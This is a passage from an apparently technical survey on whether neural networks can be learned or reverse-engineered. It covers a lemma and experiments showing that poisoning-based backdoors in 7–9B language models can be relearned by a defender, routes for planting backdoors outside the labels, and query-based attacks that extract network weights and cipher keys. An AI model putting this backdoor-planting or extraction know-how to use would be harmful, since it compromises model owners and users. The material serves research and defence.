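In *The subset parity learning problem*, Vaintrob applies the circuit result to training. Training is an efficient algorithm that works from samples, so it can do no better than B. Vaintrob concludes that no learning method can guarantee a sufficiently accurate result.

This view is right if the guarantee has to cover every function that a small network can compute. If LWR or the lattice problems are hard, then for any training method there are two-layer networks whose behaviour it will fail to reproduce. But a particular trained network can still be accurate. Anyone can measure its accuracy on fresh samples from the same distribution, and many networks do well. No single function is hard for every learner, as *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) notes.

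Vaintrob's conclusion about language models is more cautious. If training them involves problems like parity, they probably don't find the best algorithm that fits their data. Vaintrob doesn't think it's obvious that training involves such problems, and when a commenter called this the crux, Vaintrob was unsure which way to lean.

The results show that knowing a network's general form is not enough to reverse-engineer it. B may know that the hidden network has two layers of ReLUs, know its width, and have as many exact samples as B has time to read, and still be unable to predict the network's outputs. A method that recovers networks must rely on some further fact about them. Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023), in *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, argue that efficient learning seems to need assumptions about both the inputs and the weights.

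### Are the hard networks too contrived?

Someone designed all of these hard networks. The lifted ones have steep ramps in exactly the right places and a secret built into the weights, so it's fair to doubt that anything similar turns up in practice.

Daniely and colleagues tested whether the hardness depends on such precise design. In their setting, an opponent chooses the weights, and then Gaussian noise shifts every weight and bias. The learner only has to succeed on the shifted network, with probability at least 3/4. Networks with three layers of ReLUs remain hard to learn on Gaussian inputs if local pseudorandom generators exist. Networks with two layers remain hard to learn on inputs made by adding noise to random bits.

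The objection holds for a single layer, where noise in the weights does help, but it fails for three layers. In 2021 Awasthi and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm for one layer of ReLUs on Gaussian inputs. It works whenever the weight matrix is non-degenerate, which roughly means that no unit's weights are close to a combination of the others'. Adding a little random noise to the weights almost always makes the matrix non-degenerate.

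But the opponent also chooses the size of the noise. The theorem shows that each hard network has many hard neighbours, not that hard networks are common. For a network with 1,000 weights, a region around it that spans 1% of each weight's possible range makes up only one part in 10^2,000 of all possible settings.

Results are mixed for networks whose weights are drawn entirely at random. *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* (2023) shows that, for any fixed error ε, a polynomial-time algorithm can learn most constant-depth networks with a standard random initialisation to within ε. This holds for any distribution of inputs on a sphere of fixed radius, because low-degree polynomials approximate these networks well. The exponent in the running time may grow as ε shrinks, so the result is weaker than ordinary efficient learning. But Daniely and Vardi showed in 2020 that two-layer networks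 can be hard to learn even when their weights come from a natural random distribution, if an opponent picks the inputs. Scale may explain the difference, since the standard initialisation keeps the weights small and the network's output fairly smooth.

Random networks become harder to learn as they get deeper. *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (2019) studies networks whose units output only the sign of a weighted sum, and proves that their learnability falls exponentially with depth. In its experiments, standard deep learning methods learned shallow random networks but did much worse on deeper ones. Later proofs show hardness for random networks whose depth grows faster than log n, but only for learners that use the average product of the label and some function of the input. Training also changes the random weights it starts from, so neither the easy cases nor the hard ones settle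 whether trained networks are hard to learn.

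## The view that training installs only what can be learned again

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that these hardness results do not show that practical networks cannot be learned. Vaintrob argued that because training is an efficient learner, it must fail on some functions. It also follows that if a training run has produced a network that predicts some function well, the function can be learned from samples. B can collect similar samples, run the same procedure, and get a network that predicts about as well. This would not work for a pseudorandom function, which the original training run could not have learned either.

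### Kaneko's lemma

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a precise version of this argument for backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model. The model treats most inputs normally, but produces the attacker's chosen response to any input x that satisfies a secret rule, V(x) = 1. These inputs are called triggers. In the game, A is the attacker, V is the hidden circuit, and B is a defender who wants to recover V. If V were as hard to learn as a cipher, A could keep producing new triggers and B could never learn to recognise them.

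Kaneko considers attackers who plant the backdoor by poisoning, which means adding their own labelled examples to the training data. Let S be a list of m samples (x, V(x)), and let Train(S) be the model that results from training on it. Define a predictor h by setting h(x) = 1 if Train(S) gives the attacker's response to x, and h(x) = 0 otherwise. Suppose the model misses at most a share ε₁ of the triggers and misfires on at most a share ε₀ of the other inputs. Then

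Pr[h(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ ε₁·Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀·Pr[V(x) = 0] ≤ max(ε₀, ε₁).

Computing h takes one training run and one use of the model, and both are efficient. Training uses no information about V except S. The procedure that turns S into h is therefore an efficient learner for V, which completes the proof.

B can therefore run Train on m labelled samples and recognise triggers as reliably as A's model does. It also follows that if no efficient learner exists for V, no efficient poisoning procedure can install it. The lemma uses two error rates because triggers may be rare. If one input in a million is a trigger, a predictor that always answers 0 is almost perfectly accurate but misses every trigger. The predictor h has the same low miss rate on triggers as the model.

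The argument needs four conditions:

- V affects training only through the labels. The architecture, the initial weights, the settings and the random choices made during training must not depend on V.
- The training inputs are independent draws from the distribution on which A later judges the backdoor. A may choose this distribution with V in mind, for example so that half of the inputs are triggers.
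- B has at least m correctly labelled samples from the same distribution.
- B knows the training procedure and can afford to run it.

The first condition allows any training set that an efficient algorithm could compute from labelled samples. The lemma therefore also covers poisoned preference data, in which the attacker marks one of two responses as better.

Giving V a secret key doesn't help A. If the key is in the text the model receives when it runs, a defender with full access can read it. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so the lemma applies.

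An earlier example shows why the distributions must match. The function in that example looks random on random inputs, but its outputs on the inputs 1 to 128 are the bits of its key. A could include those 128 inputs in the training set and use a training procedure that reads the key from their labels and then computes the function everywhere. B's random samples would almost certainly include none of the 128 inputs, so B would learn nothing by running the same procedure.

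### An experiment with two secret rules

Kaneko tested the argument on lists of 16 numbers, each between 0 and 1,023. Both rules in the test have a secret list of weights w, and V(x) = 1 when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆ (mod 1,024)

is at least 512. In the first rule, one weight is 1 and the others are 0, so V only checks whether the number in one secret position is at least 512. In the second, all 16 weights are random numbers between 0 and 1,023. This dense rule is a small case of learning with rounding (LWR), since V is the leading bit of an inner product.

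For the attack, Kaneko fine-tuned four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to answer triggers with a fixed phrase. Ordinary instruction data made up nine tenths of the training set. For the defence, Kaneko fine-tuned the same base models on the same number of labelled samples to answer yes or no when asked whether a list was a trigger. The table gives the results with 10,000 triggers. Attack accuracy is the average of the accuracy on triggers and the accuracy on other inputs, so guessing scores 0.5.

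| Model | One position: attack | One position: defence | Dense: attack | Dense: defence | Dense: attack, on its own training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

For the one-position rule, attack and defence improved together as the data grew. Both were near chance with 10 triggers, and with 1,000 the attack reached 0.68 to 0.83 and the defence 0.67 to 0.79. For the dense rule, both stayed at chance at every data size. The models memorised much of the dense training data (last column), but this didn't help them on new inputs. Llama, for example, responded with the attacker's phrase to 30% of new triggers and 30% of new non-triggers.

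The dense rule is too small to test cryptographic hardness. LWR is thought to be hard when the secret vector is long, but this one has only 16 entries, or 160 bits in total. A few hundred samples determine the rule almost completely, and someone who could choose the inputs could recover the whole secret with 160 queries, ten per weight. Kaneko attributes the failure to the weakness of gradient methods on large families of nearly uncorrelated functions, which also makes them fail on parities. The result shows that fine-tuning could not install this rule, which is weaker than showing that no efficient method could learn it. The defender's failure adds little evidence, since the defence also fine-tuned the same models on the same kind of data.

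Kaneko got more practical evidence from three backdoor attacks in earlier research, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. In that order, the average attack accuracy was 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90, and the defence reached 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88. Their designers had made the attacks hard to find with particular detectors, but a defender with labelled examples could relearn all three.

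### Transformers trained on pseudorandom number generators

If training installs only what can be learned, it matters how complicated a learnable function can be. Two studies trained transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on pseudorandom number generators designed for speed, not security.

Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, used linear congruential generators, which compute each number from the previous one by

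x_{t+1} = a·x_t + c (mod m).

With m = 16, a = 5 and c = 3, a sequence that starts at 0 continues

0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9.

The sequence looks irregular, but each number is 4 more (mod 16) than the one four places earlier. In general, when m is a power of two and the sequence runs through all m values, the last k binary digits repeat every 2^k steps. With the modulus fixed at 2,048, a one-layer transformer with one attention head learned to continue sequences whose a and c were not in its training data. Larger experiments succeeded for a fixed modulus of up to 2^32, and for moduli absent from the training data up to 2^16.

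Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained transformers on permuted congruential generators. These keep a hidden state that follows the same formula, but they shift, XOR and rotate its bits and drop some of them before each output. The transformers still learned to predict the outputs for unseen a and c, with moduli up to 2^22. They needed about ½√m earlier outputs to exceed 90% accuracy, or 1,024 for the largest modulus. On a simpler generator with modulus 2^16 that output only the top bit of its state, a transformer reached 95% accuracy by the 256th output.

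So a function can look random to many statistical tests and still be learnable by ordinary training. But these generators are far from cryptographically secure. The default generator in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, is of the permuted kind with a modulus of 2^128, so ½√m would be about nine billion billion outputs. Yet Tao and Barkeshli cite a hand-designed attack that, given the multiplier, recovers the generator's hidden state from 64 outputs in at most 20,000 hours of processor time. They leave secure generators as an open question. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) reviews attempts to train networks to attack ciphers, and reports that these failed on ciphers in use and partly succeeded on weakened versions.

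The second study also found a case in which rerunning only the last stage of training would fail. When Tao and Barkeshli trained a model directly on sequences with modulus 2^20, it was only 4% accurate at the 640th output after 75,000 steps. Training went much better when they started from a model that had already learned modulus 2^18. Someone with the same computing budget but samples only from the larger generator could not have repeated that success by the same method.

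### Secrets that do not pass through the labels

If A can edit the weights, the lemma does not help B. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues, who compiled cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights. A could also tamper with the random choices in training. Goldwasser and colleagues planted a backdoor in a simple kind of network this way, changing only the random numbers used by an otherwise honest training procedure. Other options are to optimise the training inputs against the secret, or to have the model consult an outside service that holds the key. According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor uses a route other than the labels, and no known poisoning attack uses such a route to become cryptographically hard to recover.

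These routes require an attacker, so they matter less for a network trained in good faith. But such training can also violate the first condition, because training data often include more than inputs and final answers.

### Training on worked steps

Suppose C is an AND of several threshold gates. Under the lattice assumptions in the previous section, no efficient learner can predict such functions in general from pairs (x, C(x)). Now suppose each training sample also lists the output of every gate. B can then learn each gate separately, because every sample gives a linear inequality in that gate's unknown weights, and linear programming can find weights that satisfy them all. After learning the gates, B can join them into a network that outputs only the final answer. Someone who sees only that network's inputs and outputs faces the original hard problem.

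Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) proved a result of this kind in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* for models that write their answer one symbol at a time, as language models do. Their model applies one threshold gate to the last d bits of a string, appends the output to the string, and repeats this T times. The final output is the answer, and the earlier outputs are the worked steps, often called a chain of thought.

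For example, let d be 2 and suppose that the gate outputs 1 when

u·(last bit) + v·(bit before it) + b ≥ 0.

Starting from 01, a gate with u = v = −1 and b = 1 appends 1, then 0, then 1. Someone who sees all three bits learns that

u + b ≥ 0, u + v + b < 0, v + b ≥ 0.

These inequalities are linear, so they are easy to solve even when there are many. Someone who sees only the final 1 doesn't know which two bits came before it. There are four possibilities, each with its own set of inequalities, and with T steps there are 2^(T−1) possibilities.

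Joshi and colleagues show that when the samples include the steps, linear programming learns these functions in polynomial time. If the samples include only the final answers, no efficient learner can predict even slightly better than chance, provided that threshold circuits of some constant depth are hard to learn. This hardness follows from the security of RSA, among other assumptions. About d² samples with only the final answers are enough to determine the function well, so the difficulty is entirely computational.

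In April 2026, *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* strengthened this result by proving that learning from final answers is hard even for much shorter chains of steps. It also showed that correct steps do not always help. Suppose C can be written both as an AND of some gates and as an OR of others. When C(x) = 1, all the gates in the AND output 1, and when C(x) = 0, all the gates in the OR output 0. If the training data give the AND's steps only for inputs with answer 1, and the OR's steps only for inputs with answer 0, then every step equals the answer and adds no information. The decryption functions of a lattice-based cryptosystem can be written in both ways, so learning them stays hard even when every sample includes correct steps and a label for their source. Learning becomes easy again if all the steps come from one source.

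Worked steps can make even a keyed cipher learnable. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023) proves that for any efficiently computable function, there is a dataset from which a very simple model, linear in its input, learns to approximate it. The dataset includes the steps of the computation. So if A knows the key and writes out the steps, training can install a function that nobody could learn from its inputs and outputs alone. This is consistent with Kaneko's lemma, because no efficient algorithm could have computed those steps from the final answers.

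The finished network need not show any sign of the intermediate steps it was trained on. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, trained a four-layer transformer to compute the parity of 16 secret positions out of 30. They arranged the computation as a tree that combines the 16 bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on up to the answer. At first the training data included every intermediate result. In each later stage, they blanked out another level of the tree, and the network learned to compute that level internally. By the end, it gave the parity in a single pass with 100% accuracy.

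Gradient methods with polynomially many samples fail in general on such parities when they see only the answers, so a defender who reran the training without the steps should expect to fail. But the labels are exact, so B could find the secret positions by Gaussian elimination from about 50 samples, and the difficulty of retraining therefore doesn't make the network hard to learn. The transformer was simplified, with fixed internal switches that matched the levels of the tree.

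Easier versions of a task can play the same role as steps. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) trains a model on the parity of the first few bits of the input and adds one more bit in each phase. Each sample has only one label, but the early labels are parities of fewer bits, which someone with samples of only the full parity would not have.

How much of this applies to language models depends on their training data. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* points out that fine-tuning data contain explicit worked solutions and that the earlier stages of training supply some implicitly. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), however, notes that supervision on intermediate steps is difficult to obtain at large scale. Neither observation shows that a language model has learned anything cryptographically hard, but they mean that B cannot assume a language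 model's behaviour can be learned from its final answers just because training produced it.

### Rare behaviour and the cost of a rerun

B may also be unable to get the samples. Suppose A trained a backdoor on 10,000 triggers, and one ordinary input in a billion is a trigger. B would need about ten trillion ordinary inputs to collect that many triggers. B can label any input by running the model, but still doesn't know which inputs to try.

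Kaneko compared the data needed for attack and defence, using rules that fire when all of k fixed strings appear in the text, for k from 1 to 10. When the defender received correct labels, attack and defence needed similar amounts of data to reach 95% accuracy, never differing by more than one step on a scale that roughly tripled at each step. Kaneko then gave the defender no labels and used Piccolo, a method that searches a model for likely trigger strings. The defender tested inputs built from those strings and labelled them by the model's response. This took no extra data for one or two strings, and about one step more for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% even with 10,000 samples. These rules are easy to learn from good samples, so the difficulty was finding the triggers.

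Even with the right samples, a rerun takes as much computation as the original training. This counts as efficient in theory because training takes polynomial time, but for a large language model it may mean buying the data and computing power for the whole run again. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) suggests that differences between polynomial running times, which cryptography usually ignores, may matter in machine learning. If n is a million, for example, an n³ procedure takes a million times as long as an n² one.

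### A copy without an explanation

A successful rerun gives B a second network that predicts the same rule as the first. This may be of little use for prediction, because B may have had the first network all along. It also doesn't show B how the first network works, because the second needs explaining too.

The copy may not contain the secret that A used. In the earlier example, the labels are bits of g(k), where g is a one-way function. A trained network can store those bits as a table without finding the key k. A complete explanation of this network would describe the table but not the key, although A's circuit computes every output from k.

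Tao and colleagues did find out how their transformers predicted linear congruential generators, but only through a separate analysis. They wrote the predictions in binary and found that more digits became correct each time the number of earlier values the model had seen reached a power of two. A network would produce this result if it looked back 2^k places, copied the last k digits, and worked out the others from the simpler pattern that remains. The structure of the model's internal number representations and attention supported this account. For moduli not seen in training, they found that the model first estimated the modulus and then used its prime factors.

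Networks can predict the permuted generators accurately, but researchers have not yet worked out the complete method the networks use. Tao and Barkeshli found that the network grouped numbers by the lengths of the runs of zeros in their binary form, a property that rotating the bits does not change. This fits a generator that rotates its output. The same grouping appeared at larger moduli, which may explain why training on a smaller modulus helped.

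## The view that ordinary networks can be recovered by chosen queries

Retraining gives B a copy that makes similar predictions. If B can choose the inputs, B can sometimes work out the hidden network's actual weights, though B may still not understand the network. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) treats this task as an attack on a cipher, with the weights in place of the key. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand attackers who choose the messages. Nobody designs neural networks to withstand such attackers, so Carlini and colleagues would find it deeply surprising if networks did.

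The attacks rely on the piecewise linearity of ReLU networks, a property that ciphers lack. A ReLU network's input space divides into regions, and within each region the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) identifies this property as a key reason why polynomial-time attacks on networks are feasible.

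### Finding a neuron from its kink

Suppose the hidden network has two inputs and a single ReLU:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(3x₁ − x₂ + 1).

B knows the general form but not the numbers. B can query any real-valued x and sees f(x) to many decimal places.

B first searches along a line for a kink, a point where the slope changes. Take the line x₂ = 0. Near x₁ = −1 the output stays at 0, so the slope there is 0. At x₁ = 1 the output is 8, and it rises by 0.006 when x₁ rises by 0.001, so the slope is 6. The lines through these two points, y = 0 and y = 6x₁ + 2, cross at x₁ = −1/3. B queries that point and gets 0, which is the value of both lines there, so B accepts it as the kink. Any other output would mean the interval had more than one kink, and B would split the interval and search each part.

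B then measures the gradient on each side of the kink by nudging one input at a time. It jumps from (0, 0) to (6, −2), which is the neuron's weight vector (3, −1) multiplied by its outgoing weight, 2. The bias b follows from the position of the kink, because the ReLU's input must be zero there:

6·(−1/3) − 2·0 + b = 0, so b = 2.

B therefore writes down ReLU(6x₁ − 2x₂ + 2), which is the same function as f. B cannot learn from any query that the original had an outgoing weight of 2. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant, leaves every output unchanged. Reordering the neurons in a layer also leaves every output unchanged. Exact recovery of a network means recovery up to changes of this kind.

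In a larger network, the other neurons also contribute to the gradient, but they contribute equally on both sides of the kink, so the jump still isolates one neuron. However, B may not be able to tell which side of the kink is active. For example, ReLU(6x₁ − 2x₂ + 2) and ReLU(−6x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) have the same kink and the same jump. They differ only by the linear function 6x₁ − 2x₂ + 2, which other neurons could supply.

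This leaves one unknown sign for each neuron. The sign is easy to find if B can move one neuron's value up and down while keeping the other neurons in its layer fixed, because the output changes only in the active direction. B often can't do this, especially when a layer has more neurons than inputs. In that case the 2020 method tries every combination of signs in the layer, which is 2^256 combinations for 256 neurons.

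### Removing a layer and repeating

Once B knows the first layer, B can compute its outputs for any input and attack the rest as a network with one fewer layer. To do this, B must sort the kinks by layer. All the kinks of a first-layer neuron lie on one flat surface, so they give the same weight direction. The surface for a deeper neuron bends wherever an earlier neuron switches on or off. Its kinks in different places therefore usually give unrelated directions, so B keeps the directions that recur.

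Beyond the first layer, each kink gives B only part of a neuron's weights. On average, half of the neurons in the previous layer are off at any given point, and the weights from those neurons have no effect there. B therefore finds several kinks of the same neuron and joins the parts. If one kink gives (2, 4, ?) and another gives (?, 6, 9), B multiplies the first by 1.5 so that the shared entries match, and gets (3, 6, 9).

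Small errors also grow from layer to layer. Carlini and colleagues found that an error of one in a million in the first layer's weights became one in ten thousand in the second, which could prevent reconstruction of the third. They added a step that finds more kinks for each recovered neuron and uses them to refine its weights.

### Larger and deeper networks

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab et al., 2023) replaced the exhaustive search for signs with a polynomial-time test. At a kink, B nudges the input in the direction that changes the target neuron most, and then in the opposite direction. The ReLU blocks the change on the inactive side, so the side with the larger effect on the output is usually the active one. A single test can be wrong, so B combines the results from 200 kinks per neuron. Canales-Martínez and colleagues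 found all 2,048 signs in an image classifier with about 1.2 million weights.

But that experiment did not recover the whole network. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, point out that it assumed B already knew the absolute values of the weights, and that the existing method for finding those values failed in practice beyond the third layer. At deeper layers, B's equations did not always determine the weights, and B could mistake a later layer's kinks for those of the current one. Liu and colleagues corrected both problems and recovered networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each from queries alone.

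Their copy of an image classifier contained 99.9% of the weights that could affect the output but was accurate on only 73% of the input space they tested. A single missing weight in a deep layer can affect a large share of inputs. Current methods also can't recover some weights. If all of a neuron's kinks lie where an earlier neuron is off, they contain no information about the weight between the two, even if both neurons are active elsewhere. When Liu and colleagues doubled the width to sixteen neurons per layer, the attack stopped at the seventh layer.

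All these attacks assume that B knows the number of layers and their widths. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed that assumption in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*. In one version of their attack, B guesses a layer's width and raises the guess step by step. When the guess is too high, the surplus neurons get weights of zero in the next layer, and B can count them. The attack found the right architecture for every network they tested.

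| Result | Hidden layers | Parameters | Cost | What B recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 1, with 128 neurons | 100,480 | 3 million queries, under an hour | Whole network, with outputs within 4 × 10^−8 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 3, with 20, 10 and 10 neurons | 1,110 | 230,000 queries | Whole network |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | 8, with 256 neurons each | 1.2 million | 32 minutes on 256 cores | Signs only |
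| Liu and colleagues | 8, with 8 neurons each | About 25,000 | 930 million queries, 19.5 hours | 99.9% of the weights that matter |
| Shen and colleagues | 2, with 64 neurons each | About 55,000 | 8 million queries, 44 minutes | Whole network and its architecture |

The largest network that anyone has fully recovered in this way therefore appears to have about 100,000 parameters and only one hidden layer. Parameter counts also overstate the difficulty of the deeper recoveries. In the eight-layer network, all but about 500 of the weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to attack. By comparison, the language models in Kaneko's backdoor experiments had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

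These attacks rely on experiments and heuristic arguments. But in 2023, Amit Daniely and Elad Granot proved that a polynomial-time algorithm can use chosen inputs to recover networks with one hidden layer and a large class of three-layer networks (two hidden layers and an output layer). The weights must be in general position, meaning that they avoid certain unlikely coincidences. For one hidden layer, Shen and colleagues note, the algorithm works without being given the width.

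### Labels alone and other activations

Many services return only a label, such as "dog" or "cat", so B cannot measure slopes. B can still find the boundary between two labels by repeatedly halving the distance between a "dog" input and a "cat" input. The boundary is flat within each linear region and bends where a neuron switches. B compares the boundary's direction on the two sides of a bend, much as B did with gradients at a kink.

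*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presented the first attack of this kind that aimed to produce a functionally equivalent copy. It handled networks of up to about 100,000 parameters within several hours on one processor core, but *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) notes that the attack's running time is exponential in general. In 2025, a group that included Carlini and the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method they described as polynomial-time. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* disputed this, arguing that the number of queries can grow exponentially with the network's depth.

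In its experiments on trained networks, the 2025 group also read the networks' internal states to find signs. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) reports the first complete recovery of trained deep networks from labels alone. Its method infers each sign from the angles between the neuron's weight direction and the boundary on either side of a bend. About 50 bends per neuron are usually enough, and B has often collected that many already. *Normal Alignment* (2026) gives another polynomial-time method for finding the signs from labels.

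Ito and colleagues attacked classifiers of handwritten digits and of clothing, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. The copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of 100,000 test inputs of random Gaussian noise. This figure does not directly measure agreement on pictures of digits or clothes.

The kink method also works for other activations with sharp bends. Leaky ReLU, for example, multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of replacing them with 0. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) extends the attack to a version that learns this constant during training. Smooth activations such as the sigmoid have no kinks, and Carlini and colleagues considered this the only fundamental limit of their method. At the CRYPTO conference in August 2026, Asselineau and colleagues presented an attack on networks with non-linear activations.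 *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) covers convolutional networks, which are widely used for images.

The choice of activation can greatly affect how much of a network is recovered. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker privileged access to gradients and internal values. On their largest artificial network, they recovered 51 to 57 neurons in the deepest hidden layer with leaky ReLU and none with ordinary ReLU. A likely reason is that a leaky ReLU never blocks a signal completely. Even with the extra access, their reconstructions of two image classifiers agreed with the originals on only 56% and 58% of predictions.

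### Ciphers written as networks

If AES is secure, its network version is unpredictable on strings of bits. But the network also accepts inputs such as 0.3 or −7, for which AES has no defined output. *Deep Neural Cryptography* (Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a cipher stays secure when B can use such inputs.

Adi Shamir, in a talk also titled *Deep Neural Cryptography*, explains the advantage with a function that is 1 on one secret n-bit string and 0 on all others. A single ReLU can compute such a function. For the string 101 it is

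ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1).

With Boolean inputs, B may have to try nearly all 2^n strings, because an output of 0 rules out only one of them. With real-valued inputs, n queries are enough. For a 3-bit string, B starts from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and adds 3 to one coordinate at a time. The outputs are 2.5, 0 and 2.5, so the secret string is 101.

AES begins by taking the XOR of each input bit x with a key bit k. A natural way to write this with ReLUs is

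XOR(x, k) = ReLU(x − k) + ReLU(k − x),

which equals |x − k|. Suppose B sets an input to 0.01 and then to −0.01. If k is 0, the result is 0.01 both times, so the rest of the network receives the same values and gives the same output. If k is 1, the results are 0.99 and 1.01, and the final outputs usually differ. B can therefore read the key one bit at a time. In a sample run of the code for *Deep Neural Cryptography* (2026), the attack recovers all 128 bits from 512 pairs of queries.

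Clipping every input to the range from 0 to 1 blocks this test, because −0.01 becomes 0. But B can instead attack the next step, in which AES replaces each byte using a fixed table called an S-box. In the natural network version, small changes to an S-box's inputs leave its outputs unchanged only if all eight outputs are 0, which happens for only one input, 01010010. B tries all 256 values of an input byte and finds the one where small changes no longer affect the network's output. XORing that value with 01010010 gives eight bits of the key. Testing all 16 bytes takes 4,096 pairs of queries.

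Kim (2026), in *Assessing Geometric Security of AES Neural Realizations*, reports complete success on 1,000 random keys, including for AES-192 and AES-256. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, more cautiously describe the known attacks as recovering only the first-round key, which is the whole key in AES-128 but only half of it in AES-256. Their own attack on the second-round key, which contains the other half, takes about 2^39 queries.

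Gerault and colleagues also give a construction that protects the key. It resembles the lift of Daniely and Vardi, with a ramp for each input and a mask in place of the bumps. The ramp is

STEP(x) = 3·(ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)),

which rises from 0 to 1 between 1/3 and 2/3. The mask is at least 1 whenever any input lies in that range and 0 when every input is a bit. The network subtracts it from each output and replaces negative results with 0, so B sees only zeros whenever the cipher receives anything other than bits. At all other points, B could work out the network's output from the mask and the cipher's output on a string of bits. Real-valued queries therefore reveal nothing about the key that Boolean queries would not. In the published benchmarks, the protection adds between 0.3% and 2.8% to the running time.

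The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. Kim and Lee recovered the key of the protected AES-128 network with 128 queries, using an input value that STEP fails to turn into a bit. Rounding can easily cause such a failure. Just above 2^50, for example, standard 64-bit numbers are 1/4 apart. A computer then rounds x − 1/3 to x − 1/4 and x − 2/3 to x − 3/4, so STEP returns 1.5 instead of 1. Kim and Lee found a suitable value in each of four common number formats, so higher precision does not solve the problem. Restricting inputs to between 0 and 1 before applying STEP blocks their attack, but nobody has proved that the whole construction is secure with rounding.

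### Why the hardness theorems still hold

With exact arithmetic, the kink method cannot recover the protected AES network, even though it is a ReLU network. The neurons inside the cipher switch only while one of the cipher's inputs is moving between 0 and 1. The mask hides the output during that time, so B never sees their kinks. The bumps in Daniely and Vardi's lift hide kinks in the same way, which is why some constant-depth networks stay hard even when B chooses real-valued inputs.

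The extraction attacks therefore depend on generic weights. Each neuron must have kinks that affect the output, and the equations for its weights must have a unique solution. A designer can deliberately violate these conditions. Ordinary training isn't designed to violate them, but it does produce some neurons that are always off and the unreachable weights that Liu and colleagues found.

Daniely, Srebro and Vardi's result on randomly shifted weights shows that generic weights are not enough if B has only random samples. The kink method needs pairs of inputs a tiny distance apart on either side of a chosen point, and random samples almost never include such pairs. Blum and Rivest's 1993 result is that deciding whether some three-neuron network fits a given list of inputs and outputs is NP-complete. Canales-Martínez and colleagues note that this barrier probably does not apply when B can choose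 the inputs.

B also needs precise outputs. In the worked example, a step of 10^−6 in x₁ changes the output by 6 × 10^−6, and B would see no change if the network reported only four decimals. B could take larger steps, but in a network with many neurons these soon cross other kinks. The attacks that use only labels don't need precise outputs, but they rely on very fine adjustments to the inputs to locate the boundary. A language model's usual interface accepts only text, which the model processes as a sequence of items from a fixed vocabulary. Someone limited to that interface cannot change an input by a millionth, so these attacks do not transfer directly.

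## Does seeing the weights remove the obstacle?

The extraction attacks end once B has the weights. Researchers who study trained networks usually have them from the start. This is called white-box access, while black-box access means seeing only inputs and outputs. With the weights, B can predict the network's outputs by running it. B may still want to find a shorter description of what the network computes, an input that produces a given output, or a hidden rule that changes the output on a few rare inputs. People who accept the hardness theorems can still disagree about whether these tasks are hard.

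Sometimes seeing the weights removes the obstacle completely. In the natural network version of AES, for example, the key bits appear as biases in the first layer, so anyone who can read the weights can copy the key. In other networks, the answer depends on which of these things B wants and on whether someone has disguised the weights.

### Understanding a function and inverting it

A public puzzle shows the difference between these two tasks. Jane Street's *can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes a network that the trading firm built by hand. The firm released all the weights and challenged readers to work out what the network did. The network output 0 on almost every input.

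A student named Alex began with the last two layers, which compare 16 bytes from the rest of the network with 16 fixed bytes. For a computed byte v and a fixed byte t, they calculate

ReLU(v − t − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − t) + ReLU(v − t + 1),

which is 1 if v = t and 0 for any other whole number. The network gives a positive output only if all 16 bytes match. Alex could therefore read the target from the biases, but didn't know which input would produce it.

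He first tried an automatic search. He simplified the network from about two million nodes to 75,000 and turned it into a logical formula for a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. After a day the solver had cut the problem to 20,000 variables but got no further.

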